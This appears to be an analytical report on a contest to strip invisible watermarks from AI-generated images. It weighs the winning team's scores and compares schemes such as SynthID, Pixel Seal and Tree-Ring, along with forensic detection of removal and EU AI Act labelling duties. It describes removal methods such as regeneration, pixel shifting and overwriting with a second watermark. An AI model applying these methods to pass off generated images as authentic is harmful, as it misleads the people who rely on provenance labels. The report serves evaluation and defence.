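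Bulychev and colleagues conclude that keeping the method secret offers little practical protection. Their experiment supports this for published schemes, because anyone can run the encoders and collect training images. A classifier can't identify a private scheme that was missing from its training data, but the winning team needed only to sort the images by visible patterns and find treatments that worked on each group. The images that showed no pattern lost the most quality during removal, so an operator gains more from a watermark that leaves no recognisable trace than from keeping the method secret.

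## What the result shows about the robustness of watermarks

Shamshad and colleagues conclude that determined attackers can remove current invisible watermarks without visibly damaging the image, even when they don't know the watermarking method, and that this is true of fundamentally different schemes. This conclusion goes beyond what the contest tested, because it assumes that the attack would work as well on other images and that the contest's schemes resemble those that companies use. An attacker who wants to pass the image off as ordinary may also need to do more than prevent the detector from finding the watermark.

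### How firm the scores are

In the black-box track, the detector flagged 13 of 300 images, or 4.3%, after the attack. If the 300 images are a random sample of what the organisers' pipelines produce, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 7.3%. For the 11 images flagged in the beige-box track, it is 2.1% to 6.4%. Even at the upper ends of these intervals, the attack removes more than 90% of watermarks.

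These intervals account for chance in the choice of pictures but not in the choice of watermarks. The contest used only eight pipelines, and images with the same watermark tend to have the same outcome. The 600 images therefore count as only about eight cases when judging image watermarks in general.

MBZUAI's lead in detection is less secure than its success rate. It beat the runner-up by six images in the black-box track and four in the beige-box track. Every team attacked the same images, so only those on which two teams' results differed help show which did better, and the leaderboard's totals don't reveal how many there were. If all 13 of MBZUAI's failures in the black-box track were also among the runner-up's 19, two equally good methods would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. If the two teams failed on entirely different images, the figure is about 38%. In the beige-box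 track, it is 12.5% even with the most favourable overlap.

A more serious objection is that the team sorted the images by hand and tuned its settings on the same images that decided its score. The best of many scores is partly luck. In the extreme case where a team uses all 265 permitted attempts on equally good settings with independent errors, a method that misses about 9% of images in the long run could score 4.3%. Real settings fail on many of the same images, which shrinks the effect. But this calculation leaves out that a team can also use its score to adjust how it treats small groups of images.

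Tests outside the leaderboard are a better check, and their results are mixed. The San Diego students' version of the StegaStamp attack worked on their own test images, but the 7-pixel shift was much weaker against standard Tree-Ring in later tests.

The other leading teams also removed most of the watermarks, and at least one used a quite different attack on StegaStamp, which suggests that removing the watermarks didn't depend on one lucky trick. However, these teams had the same images and leaderboard, so the objection about tuning still applies.

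The phrase "even when they don't know the method" also needs qualifying. In the black-box track, the team used techniques it had developed for StegaStamp or Tree-Ring on 198 of the 300 images, and it used an attack aimed at no particular scheme on only the other 102. The track therefore shows what attackers can do when they aren't told which scheme was used but know the published schemes well.

### Newer schemes and schemes in use

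StegaStamp dates from 2019 and Tree-Ring from 2023. Google's SynthID-Image is a better guide to commercial practice. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has used it on over ten billion images and video frames, far more than the hundreds of millions MBZUAI cites. Like StegaStamp, it adds the watermark to a finished image. Unlike StegaStamp's developers, Google keeps its encoder private, so outsiders can't make the matched pairs of images on which MBZUAI trained its VAE.

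Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale, and they hardened the system against weak regeneration, such as a pass through a VAE. They also compared SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, with other schemes at the contest's 0.1% false positive rate. That comparison covers everyday changes such as compression, rotation and filters, which are much easier for a watermark to survive than deliberate removal.

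Outside researchers have since tested deliberate removal. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied nine attacks to 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator and asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether each result carried the watermark. Diffusion regeneration, the general approach that MBZUAI used on images without a visible pattern, succeeded on all 20 images, as did seven other attacks. VAE regeneration never succeeded.

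The sample is small, so 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a long-run success rate as low as 83%. Gemini also gives a verdict without a score, so the false positive rate is unknown. But the VAE result is a useful control, because Gemini could still find the watermark in processed images. The pattern also fits Google's account of which attacks it had hardened the system against.

Cao and colleagues found that some newer academic schemes resist ordinary regeneration. After diffusion regeneration, a decoder still read 92% of the bits correctly from VINE, a scheme built to survive AI editing, and 99.8% from SleeperMark, which embeds its signal by retraining the generator. The researchers' own attack, MarkNull, lowered average bit accuracy across eight schemes to 53%, close to guessing, but VINE's accuracy was still 65%. If each bit has a 50% chance of matching by luck, a 100-bit message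 needs 66 correct bits to be detected at the contest's false positive rate, so an average of 65 could leave many images detectable.

Meta's Pixel Seal is another recent scheme for finished images. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes it as the strongest image model in Meta's watermarking suite, with a 256-bit message. In most of the tests in *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), it preserved its message better than the earlier Video Seal. Neither scheme withstood the addition of a second watermark.

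Bulychev and colleagues, who built the classifier that recognises watermarking methods, tested what happens when an attacker writes a new watermark over the old one. When they knew the method, a second application of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal or Video Seal wiped out the first. No single second watermark pushed detection of ZoDiac or RoSteALS below 50%. They then let the classifier choose the second watermark, with these results on a collection of photographs at a 1% false positive rate:

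| Scheme | How it marks an image | Still detected | Message bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | Encoder for finished images | 3% | 51% |
| Stable Signature | Retrained image generator | 4% | 54% |
| Video Seal | Video encoder, used here on still images | 5% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | Encoder for finished images | 22% | 59% |
| Tree-Ring | Pattern in the starting noise | 28% | No message |
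| ZoDiac | Ring pattern added to a finished image | 46% | No message |
| WAM | Encoder that can mark parts of an image | 86% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | Bits hidden in an autoencoder's code | 99% | 75% |

Two rows fit poorly with the earlier results. ZoDiac falls slightly below the 50% floor, and the detector still found 22% of StegaStamp watermarks, although adding a second StegaStamp was supposed to erase them. Misidentification can't explain the 22%, because the classifier recognised every StegaStamp image.

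RoSteALS shows that a detector can find a watermark whose message is no longer readable. That is enough to label a picture as machine-made, but not to trace it to a particular account. Overwriting a watermark with another from the same scheme also requires that scheme's encoder. Google keeps its encoder private, but that didn't stop the generic attacks Cao and colleagues ran.

### Defences and how hard anyone has tested them

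A designer can put two different watermarks in one image, so that an attack on one leaves the other intact. Iqbal (2026), in *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking*, combined StegaStamp with HiDDeN, an older scheme that hides its message in finer detail. The attack used UnMarker, a published removal method with separate modes for fine and coarse patterns. After either mode alone, one watermark remained readable. Running both modes in turn removed both watermarks but degraded the image more. Layering therefore did not stop an attacker who only combined two existing tools.

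Google has explored a backup that doesn't depend on the watermark. The operator stores a compact numerical description, or fingerprint, of each image it generates and searches for a match when someone submits a suspect picture. An attack that keeps the picture looking the same should leave much of the fingerprint intact. Gowal and colleagues note several drawbacks. Storage grows with every image, false matches become more common as the database grows, and the operator may have to delete old entries.

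Some protections have to be in the encoder from the start, because an operator can update a detector at any time but cannot change the watermarks in images already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritize threats that they can address in the encoder, for example by tying each watermark to the content of its image so that nobody can copy it onto another image.

### Traces that removal leaves behind

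In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue that the contest did not reward everything an attacker needs to pass a fake off as ordinary. The output must also lack a forensic trace, which is a statistical mark left by the removal process.

Six neural networks were each trained to tell a different removal attack's outputs from clean images. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, every network recognised at least 99% of the outputs. A single network trained on all six attacks recognised 97.6%. Removing file information and re-encoding the images in a uniform format made no difference in the UnMarker test, so that network must have relied on the pixels.

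Goonatilake and Ateniese then ran five of the attacks on 150 watermarked images each. To succeed, an output had to defeat the watermark detector, stay within a limit on visible change and escape detection by the forensic network. Only one of the 750 outputs met all three conditions. All 150 of UnMarker's outputs met the first two, but the forensic network detected every one. The network also detected all 150 outputs of the diffusion attack by Zhao and colleagues, which removed just one watermark, so an attack can evidently leave a strong trace even when it fails to remove the watermark.

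These results depend on favourable conditions for the defender:

- **Known attacks.** Each network had seen many outputs of the attack it was looking for. The experiments don't show that it would recognise a new one.
- **Compression.** Saving UnMarker's outputs as JPEGs at quality 75 cut recognition to 74.5% at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.1% rate, quality 85 was enough to cut it from 98.3% to 27.8%.
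- **Rarity.** Suppose that one in 1,000 uploads has had a watermark removed. Among 100,000 uploads, the network would catch about 99 of the 100 attacked images and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

Goonatilake and Ateniese accordingly treat the scores as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of tampering.

The researchers also tested attackers who try to hide the traces of watermark removal. After small changes, 99.97% of one attack's outputs fell below a fixed forensic network's detection threshold, but a newly trained network separated them from clean images perfectly. In another test, the researchers steered an attack towards outputs that stand-in forensic networks classified as clean. Of 30 results, 26 lost the watermark but failed the final forensic test, and the other four passed that test but kept the watermark.

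Goonatilake and Ateniese mention the MBZUAI method but didn't test it. Its VAE and diffusion steps resemble processing that left traces in their experiments. The shift used on Tree-Ring should leave a much more obvious trace. Because the team restored the edge after the shift, the leftmost 7 columns appear twice, side by side. An investigator who knew of the method could look for the repeated strip without training a network, though an attacker could avoid leaving the strip more easily than a statistical trace.

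A remover doesn't have to leave traces, however. Goonatilake and Ateniese describe an idealised image with two parts, content that the attacker must preserve and fine detail that can change without harming the image. In their simplest example, the fine detail is a string of bits that are random in clean images and carry the watermark in marked ones. An attacker who replaces them with new random bits produces exactly the same distribution of images as an unwatermarked generator. Any test will then flag the attacked images only at its false positive rate, even if it uses the watermark key. Real images don't separate so neatly into two parts, and nobody yet knows how to build such a remover for Stable Diffusion.

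### Limits in principle

Zhao and colleagues' proof does not cover schemes like Tree-Ring, but a broader result, "Watermarks in the Sand" by Zhang and colleagues, does. As Goonatilake and Ateniese describe it, the proof assumes the attacker has two tools. A perturbation oracle makes small random edits to an image, and a quality oracle checks whether the edited image is still good enough. The attacker uses them repeatedly, keeping only the acceptable edits.

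Each step changes the image only slightly, but the image gradually drifts away from where it started. A useful detector flags very few unwatermarked images, so it would not flag most of the acceptable images that the edits could produce. If the edits can reach enough of these images, they eventually remove the watermark while keeping quality high. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

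The assumptions are plausible for generated images, since a model that fills in missing patches can make the edits and another model can rate the results. But an edited image can be high quality without closely resembling the original. When Goonatilake and Ateniese ran this attack with 50 rounds of edits, it removed the watermark from all 123 images in one test. In a separate sample, only 47 of 100 outputs stayed within their limit on visible change. An attacker who needs any good picture of a subject has an easier task than one who needs to keep a particular picture. The contest's quality score rewarded staying close to the original.

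The theorem also doesn't establish how much computation it must take to remove a watermark, and Google hopes to make it take a lot. Current figures aren't encouraging. Cao and colleagues found that UnMarker took more than 700 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, but the fast version of their own attack took half a second.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. So a provider doesn't seem to breach the Act just because a determined attacker can remove its watermark.

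The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that older systems had until 2 December 2026, so the duty now applies to both. The extension came from an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

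The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the Act, according to the Commission. The code's drafters, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), accept that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content. For images, signatories must generally combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Using both helps when ordinary handling destroys one of them, but it helps less against deliberate removal. Anyone can strip metadata, as Gowal and colleagues point out, and the attacker then has only the watermark to remove.

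Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* says that the code requires markings to withstand both typical processing, such as screenshots, and malicious removal or modification. Providers must also ban tampering in their terms of use. The law firm notes that a bad actor may still strip a robust marking and spread the unmarked image widely.

The code doesn't yet have a recognised test of that standard. Until one exists, signatories use internal benchmarks and industry best practice, and can choose whether to have outside experts attack their systems, according to PLMJ's *Informative Note*. Market surveillance authorities can review the results, but unless they demand more, a provider could rely on tests considerably milder than the contest.
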